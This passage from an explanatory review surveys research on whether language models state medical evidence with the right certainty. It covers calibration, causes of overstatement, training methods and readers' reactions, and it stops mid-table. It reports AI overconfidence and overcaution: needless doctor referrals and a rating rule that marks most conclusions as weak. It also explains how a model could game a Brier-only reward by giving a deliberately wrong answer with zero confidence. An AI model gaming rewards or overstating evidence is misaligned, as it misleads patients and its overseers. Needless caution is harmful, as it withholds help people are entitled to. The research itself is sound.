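One finding does support the idea that models represent evidence strength separately from truth. On a set of claims in which evidence grade and truth were unrelated, the pattern of activations that predicted the grade did not help predict whether a claim was true. But when Tayebi Arasteh strengthened or weakened that pattern in six models, their stated certainty changed no more than it did with a random pattern. The information may not affect the models' wording at all.

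### Why GPT-5.2 did better

These results seem to conflict with those for GPT-5.2, which worded 94.9% of its answers suitably once Maida and colleagues asked it to match its wording to the evidence. Their request didn't include the evidence grades, so the model must have got them elsewhere.

GPT-5.2 is newer than the models Tayebi Arasteh tested and probably much larger, but it is doubtful that size alone explains the difference in results. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 stated the right grade for 17.3% of claims, while Meditron, a medical model a tenth of its size, had the best result at 38.8%. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, asked two OpenAI models to rate the quality of the evidence in about 8,500 Cochrane reviews on five levels, without showing them the reviews. GPT-5 chose the right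 level for 38.8% of the reviews, and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini for 32.1%.

GPT-5.2 also had an easier task, because it only had to write advice that three specialists would consider suitably firm, not name a grade. The specialists mainly penalised it for stating weak recommendations too strongly, so a model that softened all its advice a little might have scored well.

Memory probably helped too. The European guidelines that Maida and colleagues used print the strength of each recommendation beside it, and GPT-5.2 may have learned these ratings in training or looked them up. In Wang and Chen's study, GPT-5 answered 59.1% of questions correctly when the Cochrane review behind them had few citations, and 79.1% when it had more than 100. A model that relies on memory will do worse on the obscure trials behind many supplements than on well-known evidence.

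Wang and Chen also asked GPT-4o-mini whether evidence supported each of about 2,580 recommendations from the American Heart Association. The model disagreed with the answer key on 158 of them. The key's answer was always "yes", while the model answered "unknown" 132 times and "no" 26 times. Of the 158 recommendations, 115 belonged to the association's weakest class of positive recommendation. Wang and Chen had to count these answers as errors, but they look more like appropriate caution. Here too, the wording may have helped the model, since guideline panels describe well-supported and poorly supported treatments in different terms. One disputed recommendation, for example, described a drug's effectiveness as "not well established".

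Models judge the strength of evidence better when they can read the research than when they see only one sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, GPT-5 read 24 full papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. It answered questions about each paper's sample, statistics and limitations, then scored the strength of its evidence from 1 to 5. Across the whole questionnaire, GPT-5 agreed with specialists about as well as they agreed with one another. However, 24 papers on a single question are a narrow test, and judging research methods was still one of the models' weaker skills.

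A model can describe the evidence correctly and still draw a conclusion that doesn't reflect it. Wang and Chen asked GPT-5 whether an operation that fixes the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms. The model noted that there were no randomised trials, only observational data, but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* (2026), a model given a fixed set of studies and explicit grading rules tended to make conditional recommendations on very low-certainty evidence where the human panel had stayed neutral.

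The more capable models can therefore often tell weak evidence from strong when they have the papers or know the guideline. At least some of their overstatement comes from not using that knowledge in their answers. There is much less reason to think this of the small models in Tayebi Arasteh's study.

### Stated confidence on medical exam questions

Many more researchers have asked models how confident they are in their answers to medical exam questions. In the most recent of these studies, *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

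| Model | Correct on the original questions | Average confidence on the original questions | Chose "insufficient information" after the change | Average confidence after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% |

GPT-5's confidence was close to its accuracy on the original questions, but it usually picked a wrong answer when no right one was available. Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe this as a failure to recognise missing clinical information. However, the changed questions still included all the symptoms and test results, and lacked only the right answer. A doctor who knew the diagnosis would want to choose "none of the above", and could reasonably object that the information was sufficient. GPT-5's average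 confidence also fell by 12 points, so the change affected its confidence ratings more than its choices.

The study also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The warnings barely affected accuracy or confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues count this against the models, but they hadn't removed any details, so a model was arguably right to keep its confidence the same. A better test would leave out a symptom or laboratory result that the diagnosis depends on.

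In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 questions from the same exam collection, 100 in each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average calibration error of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but ranked only fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. The models were best calibrated on skin disease (0.041) and worst on social and preventive medicine (0.141), where they were consistently too confident. Boie and colleagues didn't control for how hard or ambiguous the questions were, which may explain some of that difference.

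Older models did much worse. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in 2024 on 2,522 questions from US licensing exams. The models typically reported confidence of 90% or more whether they were right or wrong. For GPT-4o, the best of them, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 70, compared with 87 for the probability the model internally assigned to the letter it chose. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models, which averaged 76.1% confidence when right and 74.4% when wrong.

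The newer results are encouraging, but the confidence a model reports depends partly on how researchers ask for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests word the request only one way, although other wordings can give different numbers.

### Signs that models register more than they state

The gap that Bentegeac and colleagues found between stated confidence and internal probability also appears outside medicine. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model forecasting events was right only 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 93%, and 44% when it stated 75%. A linear estimator reading the model's activations had less than half the calibration error of the stated probabilities. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such estimators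 beat stated confidence in all three subject areas tested. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern in reasoning models that answered factual questions.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how a model's stated confidence could fail to match its accuracy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, one pattern of activations tracked how often the model was right, and another, almost unrelated pattern tracked the confidence it would state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls the problem a "readout failure", meaning that the information exists inside the model but doesn't reach the text.

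These experiments give better support than anything in Tayebi Arasteh's study for the idea that models register information that their answers leave out. But they concern whether an answer is correct, not how strong the evidence is.

### Why confidence in an answer is not certainty of evidence

A model's confidence on an exam question is its estimate of the chance that its answer matches the answer key. Certainty of evidence, in the GRADE sense, is how sure we can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one. A medical exam in 1986 might have asked which drugs suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack and so reduce the risk of sudden death. A well-read student could have answered flecainide with 99% confidence and got full marks. But the evidence was about extra heartbeats, a surrogate outcome, and the drug turned out to increase deaths.

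Conversely, a model can be unsure of a detail, such as the number of deaths in the trial of those drugs, when the evidence itself is strong. It can even be 95% confident that the evidence for something is weak. For example, a model with good recall should be confident that reviewers rate the evidence on magnesium for insomnia as low certainty.

Exams are a poor test of how models handle partial evidence, because examiners prefer questions with settled answers. Wang and Chen point out that most medical question sets come from well-established practice. A model could be perfectly calibrated on all of them and still overstate weak evidence, for example by writing "reduces" where it should write "may reduce".

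### Exaggeration in the training text

One possible reason models overstate evidence, even if they can sometimes judge it, is the text they learn from. A language model first learns to predict words in a huge collection of writing, so if that writing exaggerates, good predictions will too.

Scientists also contribute to this by overgeneralising, which Peters and colleagues suggest is an overlooked reason why so many published results fail to replicate. Many of the abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample already had a broad conclusion, though some of these conclusions were probably justified. Utrecht University's press office also overstated the results of Peters and Chin-Yee's own study, but one announcement can't show how often press offices do this.

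Exaggerated training text can't fully explain why models overstate findings, because models presumably trained on much of the same internet text behave very differently. Given the same medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 wrote more than four times as many broad conclusions as Claude 2. The models also broadened the conclusions even though they had been given the careful original. Differences in training text may explain some of the variation, but developers also differ in what they do with a model after training it on that text.

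### Raters who prefer confident answers

After the first stage of training, developers commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train the model to produce answers like the ones people chose. A rater who can't check the medical claims may judge partly by tone, and an answer without caveats is easier to read.

Even a slight preference could have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the firmer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical description of this training, a fully trained model's odds of writing the firm version are:

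new odds = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

Here β measures how strongly the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model used to write the firm version half the time and β is 1, it will do so 60% of the time after training. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold and the model will write the firm version 98% of the time. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows that even a mild preference for confidence among raters can make a model much more likely to write the firm version.

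The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Peters and Chin-Yee suspected it because some newer models overgeneralised more than older ones. OpenAI has also cited user feedback when announcing that it had cut caveats. Neither observation shows that raters prefer firmer answers when accuracy is equal. A rater might choose an answer with fewer caveats because the omitted ones were useless, in which case the training would be working as intended.

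### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucinations to the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. If one says "I don't know" to the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 10 of them right, the model that guesses wins by 70 to 60, although it gave 30 wrong answers.

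The incentive changes if a wrong answer loses points. With a penalty of *k*, a model that has a probability *p* of being right should answer only if:

*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point and 75% with a penalty of 3. This is Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, with a benefit of 1 and a harm equal to the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model can make errors even if its training text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. This could explain why models get details of obscure trials wrong, which is a different fault from overstating a conclusion.

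The argument about scoring fits some of Wang and Chen's results. On 1,054 of their questions about Cochrane reviews, the right answer was "no evidence", but GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to 622 of them and GPT-5 got only 37% right. On questions drawn from insurers' guidelines, GPT-4o-mini often did the opposite, answering "no evidence" to 2,923 of the 8,690 questions whose answer key was "yes". Not all of these were real errors, because another AI model had written the questions and keys, and some of the questions were vague. Even so, these answers show that GPT-4o-mini hadn't simply learned never to admit doubt.

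Scoring also explains some kinds of overstatement better than others. If the correct answer to "Does this drug prevent strokes?" is yes, then "yes, it does" and "yes, it probably does" both earn the point, but "the evidence is insufficient" does not. Such scoring discourages the last answer without discouraging the word "probably". Raters who like confident answers would discourage both. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's authors, describes the work as "entirely theoretical". According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, tests don't directly cause hallucinations, but most of them encourage guessing.

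The theory also helps show how the explanations could combine. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training leaves a model roughly calibrated, and Vempala says that penalising "I don't know" in later training destroys this calibration. But after the first stage, a model is calibrated to its training text. If 80% of articles about a supplement state its benefit as fact, a model that predicts text well will do so about 80% of the time, whatever the trials found. Later training could then make exaggerations learned from the text more common.

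### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the three explanations by training several copies of a small model and changing one thing at a time. They would invent treatments that no copy could have seen in earlier training, write a careful account and an exaggerated account of the same imaginary trials, and train half of the copies on each.

The researchers would then train every copy on pairs of equally accurate answers, one firmer than the other. For half of the copies, real raters would choose the better answer, and for the rest the researchers would toss a coin. In the last stage, some copies would get points only for answering yes or no correctly, while others would also get credit for saying "the evidence is insufficient" when that was true. With two options at each of three stages, the experiment needs eight copies. After each stage, the researchers would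 ask the copies pairs of questions that differ only in the strength of the evidence.

| Cause of overstatement | When it should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated text | Before any feedback from raters | Careful write-ups of the same trials |
| Raters' taste for confidence | After training on raters' choices, even when the text was careful | Choosing between the answers by coin toss |
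| Scoring | After the last stage, mainly as yes-or-no answers to unsettled questions | Credit for saying that the evidence is insufficient |

More than one prediction could come true, and the eight copies would show how much each cause adds.

The same models could help to settle whether overstatement comes from missing information or from a failure to express it. Tayebi Arasteh couldn't fully separate evidence from wording because the databases contained almost no near-identical claims with different grades. Researchers could write such claims themselves:

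> The large trial found a benefit, but the small trial did not.
>
> The small trial found a benefit, but the large trial did not.

The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so a program that only counts words can't tell them apart, but the first describes better evidence of a benefit. If a linear estimator could distinguish many such pairs, including pairs about new topics and in new phrasing, the model would be representing something about the evidence itself. If its answers were still equally firm for both sentences, the problem would be that its answers don't reflect that information. If the estimator failed too, the model might lack the information, or represent it in a form too complicated for a linear estimator to read.

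Small models may not behave like large ones, so developers would need to repeat the questions on versions of a large model saved before and after each stage of training. Outsiders can seldom do this because companies rarely release those versions.

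## Whether prompts and training can correct overstatement without excessive hedging

A good correction has to make a model more cautious about weak findings while leaving it firm about strong ones. A model that put "may" in every sentence would never overstate weak evidence, but it would be unhelpful because its answer about compression stockings and blood clots, where the evidence is of high certainty, would sound the same as its answer about magnesium.

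By default, a model's hedging is only a weak sign that its answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 56, where 50 is chance. An instruction that led a model to hedge every answer would remove even this small amount of information.

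### What needless caution costs

*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) asked three models 21 health questions and recorded how often each recommended an unnecessary medical visit. Gemini did so for 11 questions, GPT-5 for 4 and Qwen for none.

In one conversation, doctors had checked the user's chest pain more than 20 times, found it benign and advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini still gave the standard advice to see a provider if worried, which could feed the anxiety the doctors were trying to reduce. Qwen referred to the earlier medical advice and offered harmless explanations for the pain.

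With so few questions, Gemini's rate of 52% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The score counts only unnecessary referrals, so a model that never referred anyone to a doctor would get zero, the best possible score. Qwen's result could therefore reflect good judgement or just a tendency not to refer people.

### Vague and specific instructions

Most models exaggerated more when Peters and Chin-Yee asked them to be accurate. Maida and colleagues, however, greatly improved GPT-5.2's wording by naming the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

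A summary can follow the first request and still leave out a trial's dose and duration, whereas the second request gave the model a standard that guideline panels publish. But the two studies used different models, tasks and scoring, so they can't show that the wording of the requests explains their different results.

Belem and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing general and specific instructions on the same five models. They first told the models to keep the meaning, then added an instruction not to include unsupported content, and finally added one to keep the original level of certainty. The two general instructions reduced upward and downward shifts in certainty about equally, so the models still tended to overstate until the instructions mentioned certainty.

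Even with all three instructions, the models overstated certainty in 19.4% of the paraphrases, down from 26.7%, and understated it in about 21%. The errors cancel out on average, but an understatement in one patient's answer doesn't correct an overstatement in another's. Belem and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing models worked examples or adding a checker that rejects any rewrite whose certainty differs from the source.

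### An explicit rule that was too cautious

If naming a standard helps, having software apply it by a fixed rule might help more. Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026), in *CalBrief*, tried this on research about AI. They assembled 16 packages of related papers, on subjects such as how well AI agents use websites, and wrote 96 conclusions that a reader might draw from them. People then rated 61 of the conclusions as moderate, meaning the papers supported them directly, and 35 as weak, meaning the support was partial, indirect or narrow.

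In the CalBrief system, a language model first identifies what each paper contributes and what evidence is missing. A fixed rule then rates each conclusion by going through these steps in order:

1. If no paper supports the conclusion, the rating is "insufficient evidence".
2. If a relevant gap remains, such as the lack of any test outside the original benchmark, the rating is "uncertain".
3. If at least two papers support the conclusion in complementary ways and no serious gap remains, the rating is "moderate".
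4. Otherwise, the rating is "weak".

The rule matched the human ratings on 3 of the 96 conclusions, whereas rating every conclusion "moderate" would have matched 61. Of the 61 conclusions that people rated moderate, the rule rated 2 as moderate, 22 as weak, 16 as uncertain and 21 as having insufficient evidence. It never rated a weak conclusion as moderate, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only overstatement.

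To find out what went wrong, Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to rate the same conclusions directly, then added parts of the system one at a time. The score in the table is the average F1 for the two ratings in the answer key, and a perfect score is 1.

| Set-up | Average score | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible ratings, moderate and weak | 0.530 | – |
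| "Uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" added | 0.223 | 63% |
| Notes on gaps and scope added | 0.219 | 1% |
| The full CalBrief system, with its rule | 0.041 | 36% |

Most of the loss came from offering the two extra ratings, but part of this is an artefact of the scoring. The answer key contained only "moderate" and "weak", so a model that chose "uncertain" was always marked wrong, even when the evidence was thin.

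Fu and colleagues therefore scored the answers again, counting both extra ratings as "weak". Claude Sonnet's best score rose from 0.270 to 0.647, above its 0.555 with two ratings. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash didn't beat their two-rating scores. So the extra ratings had carried useful information in one of the three models.

The rule itself is harder to defend. Even with the more favorable rescoring, in which Fu and colleagues counted "uncertain" ratings as moderate, CalBrief scored 0.529, lower than all three models had scored with two ratings and no rule.

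One of the rule's mistakes was to treat narrow claims as poorly supported. "Method A beat method B on this benchmark" can be well supported by results from that benchmark alone, while "method A reasons better" needs much more evidence. The human raters had instructions not to lower a rating for limited scope alone, but the rule lowered it anyway because nobody had tested the method elsewhere.

Reviewers have high certainty that compression stockings prevent symptomless clots on long flights. The lack of a trial on bus journeys would weaken a claim about bus passengers, but it doesn't weaken the finding about flights. A claim that mentions only flights already states its limit, so marking it down would count that limit twice. It would also remove any incentive to write precisely, because careful and sweeping claims would both get a low rating.

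Fu and colleagues also tried a version that was not allowed to lower ratings for scope alone. It matched the human ratings on only 1 of the 96 conclusions, so the rule must have had other flaws too.

This was a small pilot on papers about AI, and two people independently rated the strength of only 12 conclusions, though they agreed on all 12. An answer key with more levels would be a better test of justified doubt, because researchers could count it separately from needless doubt. For example, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) has models choose among "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect".

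### Training a model to judge whether it has enough evidence

A doctor who isn't sure of a diagnosis can often order another test. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, described a way to train a model to recognise when it needs more information. The method, called SuffiCE, has four steps:

1. Researchers divide each clinical case into the patient's history, physical examination, imaging and other tests. They make several versions of the case that contain different parts, while the correct diagnosis stays the same.
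2. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of correct answers is its success rate for that version.
3. The researchers show the version again and ask whether the model should answer now or seek more information. The probability that the model gives to "answer now" is its confidence, which it produces before attempting a diagnosis.
4. They train a copy of the model to bring this confidence closer to the success rate.

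If *s* is the success rate and *c* is the confidence, the training tries to minimise this loss:

*L* = −*s* log *c* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *c*)

The loss is lowest when the model's stated confidence, *c*, equals the share of attempts it gets right, *s*. If the model gets a version right 4 times out of 10, the loss is about 0.67 at 40% confidence and about 2.77 at 99%.

Li and colleagues set two criteria for good confidence. It should be calibrated, meaning that it matches the success rate, and when the evidence changes, it should change by as much as the success rate does.

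Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly 20% of the time from the history alone and 100% of the time with a biopsy as well. A constant confidence of 60% would match the average success rate but would not show that the biopsy matters. The squared difference between confidence and success rate would be 0.16 with or without the biopsy, all of it caused by ignoring the change in evidence.

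One test case was a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray can show that the bowel is blocked, but only a biopsy confirms the cause.

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

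The trained model was still much too confident when it had only the patient's history. But if its developers told it to answer only when it was more than 80% confident, it would wait for the biopsy result, whereas the untrained model would have answered from the history alone.

Li and colleagues tested SuffiCE with four models on emergency admissions, exam-based clinical cases and general questions that require several facts. It reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised the AUROC by up to 16 points. Simple rescaling of the original confidence accounts for much of the larger gains. For example, SuffiCE lowered Qwen3.5-9B's Brier score on the exam-based cases from 0.268 to 0.107, but rescaling alone lowered it to 0.134.

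Unlike rescaling, SuffiCE can change which cases a model is most confident about. When a model answered only the half of the exam-based cases in which it was most confident, it got 74.0% right after training, compared with 65.4% before.

The method can also make a model too cautious. Qwen3.5-9B was right about half the time on the exam-based cases and about 81% of the time on the emergency admissions. Training on the exam-based cases made it underconfident about the admissions, where its Brier score was worse than without training (0.167 against 0.124), although it got better at distinguishing which admissions it was likely to get right. Developers who train a model on hard questions should therefore check that it hasn't become underconfident on easy ones.

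SuffiCE learns whether a model can give the accepted answer, not how settled the science is. Every case in the study had a known answer, and more information could help the model find it. But nobody has run a large trial of magnesium for sleep, so a model given all the existing trials should still write "may".

Researchers could adapt the method to this problem. They could show a model one magnesium trial, then three, then all of them. Experienced reviewers would grade the evidence in each set, and the researchers would train the model to match its wording to those grades.

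### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence, *q*, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

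reward = *r* − (*q* − *r*)²

Here *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and 0 at 0%.

If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could cheat by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence. That answer would score 0, while an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would average −0.24.

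Adding the point for a correct answer removes the problem. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *p*, the average reward is:

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

The honest 40% answer now scores 0.16 on average, and the deliberate mistake still scores 0. Because an honest answer's average score, *p*², rises with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. A logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, would not have this property. The honest 40% answer would average about −0.27, so the deliberate mistake would score higher.

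Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer from incomplete information. Its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with the usual reward. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%, so better calibration didn't require the model to give up on questions it could answer.

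Prompting had a much smaller effect. Telling the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On six other sets of questions, none of them a medical test, the new reward gave an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the usual one. This is a large improvement, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

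A developer could use this reward for partial evidence by asking the model for the probability that a forthcoming trial will find a benefit, then calculating the reward once the result is known. This would be slow, and old trials would be a poor substitute because their results may already be in the model's training data.

### Training on checklists and reasoning steps

Developers can also reward a model for meeting a checklist. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The checklist takes away 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants. It gives 8 points for explaining that saffron may support mood but isn't enough treatment on its own, and 6 for recommending a health professional. The original model made the false claim, while the trained model avoided it and earned the points for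 both the explanation and the recommendation.

A refusal would avoid the penalty but earn neither reward, so this kind of checklist discourages both empty caution and overstatement. However, this is a single example that the paper uses to illustrate an improvement. The model also learns the judgement of whoever wrote the checklist, which may not match a published grade.

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to teaching a model how to assess evidence. They worked with clinicians on a checklist for five steps: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. During training, another language model scored each step, and a correct final answer also earned a reward.

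With this training, a 4-billion-parameter model's appraisal score rose from 26.1 to 48.5 out of 100. Its average accuracy on seven medical tests was 61.2%, compared with 56.5% when Zhang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. In a smaller model, removing the reward for appraisal lowered the appraisal score by about 9 points.

But "appraisal" here mostly meant checking whether a passage was relevant and supported the answer. In one example, the trained model preferred a passage that linked a sign in the eye directly to copper deposits over one that only listed possible diseases. That skill is useful, but it differs from recognising that three small trials provide only low-certainty evidence. Zhang and colleagues scored reasoning steps and exam answers, so a model could do well on both and still write "reduces" instead of "may reduce". They also warn that a model might learn to satisfy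 the checklist while still making unsupported claims.

### Giving the model the evidence grade

Where reviewers have already graded the evidence, a model could look up the grade instead of estimating it. Search systems that rank papers by quality are a partial step toward this. In *META-RAG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first gave each paper points for its type and recency, then had a language model judge how well the researchers had run the study. They also scored how closely the study's participants, treatment and outcomes matched the user's question, much as GRADE reviewers check for indirectness. The answering model received the best papers in ranked order.

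On 300 medical exam questions, Llama 3 8B got 44.0% right with these papers, 38.7% with no papers and 32.6% with papers chosen without the quality ranking, so poorly chosen papers were worse than none. The other three models gained less, and all four were small and are now old. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether the wording of the answers suited the evidence.

Ranking papers is also a poor substitute for grading a body of evidence. Systematic reviews normally rank at or near the top, so Mah and Pitre's review of magnesium could score highly even though it rated the evidence as low or very low certainty. Another step in META-RAG removes studies that disagree strongly with the rest, unless their methods score well. For magnesium, that disagreement is one of the reasons for doubt, so a model that never saw the conflicting trials could easily sound too certain.

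Maida and colleagues suggest giving the model the guideline text with the strength of each recommendation and the quality of its evidence. They also suggest having it report the recommendation and the evidence quality separately. They tested neither idea, but with either one, the model would not have to infer a grade that a panel has already published.

A system could also check an answer claim by claim. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes this for questions with mixed evidence, so that a model needn't choose between answering everything and refusing. For magnesium, the system might keep a claim that it slightly improves insomnia and withhold a claim that it lengthens sleep. The system chose the right action in about 90% of test cases. However, the test labels were approximate, and the paper doesn't claim that the results would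 hold for new clinical sources.

### Matching the methods to the three views

The easiest way to try to match wording to graded certainty is with a prompt that names the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence. A developer can add it to every conversation, so users don't need to know what GRADE is. Supplying the published grade as well would probably help most with obscure treatments, whose grades a model is less likely to have memorized. CalBrief is a good reason not to use an untested rule to assign a grade where none exists.

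The reward used by Damani and colleagues best suits the view that answers should give calibrated probabilities. If mechanisms help to predict which treatments work, a model that ignored them would receive less reward, even though the reward doesn't explicitly require counting mechanisms as evidence.

If answers should serve the person's decision, SuffiCE is useful because a developer can compare the trained model's confidence with a threshold. In the Hirschsprung case, the model's confidence was 51% after it saw the X-ray. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 75% and the model should ask for the biopsy. If a wrong answer did half as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 33% and the model could answer. Checklists also fit this view, since they can reward a model for mentioning the price of magnesium or asking about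 kidney disease.

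## What readers take from qualified and unqualified answers

The case for matching wording to graded certainty depends heavily on readers noticing the difference between "may reduce" and "reduces". Supporters of calibrated probabilities doubt that words can convey certainty reliably, so they prefer numbers. Others want answers to serve a decision and care mainly about what the reader does next. Researchers have tested parts of all three views, though mostly by asking people what they believed or intended.

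### One finding in three wordings

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters and colleagues asked 192 laypeople and 240 experts to rate 18 research conclusions, half from psychology and half from biomedicine. The laypeople had at most a bachelor's degree, and most of the experts were psychologists or biomedical researchers. Participants saw each conclusion as a generic statement ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

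All the ratings used five-point scales. Impact meant how likely the rater was to read more about the finding, share it or use it. The table shows how much each group's ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely the finding applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
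| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, although each of those groups had only about 20 people. Knowing the field therefore seems to matter more than having a postgraduate degree. When a chatbot passes a researcher's finding on to a patient, it may rate that finding more highly than either the researcher or the patient would.

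Across all groups, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a finding applies by 0.36 points, and hedges lowered them by 0.30. Psychologists narrowed past-tense claims by about half a point more than laypeople did, so the past tense is a weak signal of a finding's limits to laypeople, the readers who most need one.

The team also asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% preferred the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, and DeepSeek in 4%. "Might" was also unpopular with people. One wrote that a conclusion with "might" in it "doesn't need any study at all to say that", an objection that could also apply to GRADE's "may".

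Fifty runs of one chatbot are weak evidence about other models. No one established how widely the 18 findings apply, so the experts may sometimes have been too strict.

### How sure a model seems

Many answers contain no statement of confidence, so readers have to judge their reliability from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The questions came from exams and trivia collections, and the three models are now old. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 75 to 78. The estimates of people who read the models' explanations reached only 59 or 60, little better than the 50 expected from guessing.

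Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence in the answers rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A checklist that rewards a model for adding points could therefore make its answers more convincing than they should be.

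When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer when the model was unsure. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

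### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look for answers elsewhere. One group got no AI answers. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "It's not clear, but".

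| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
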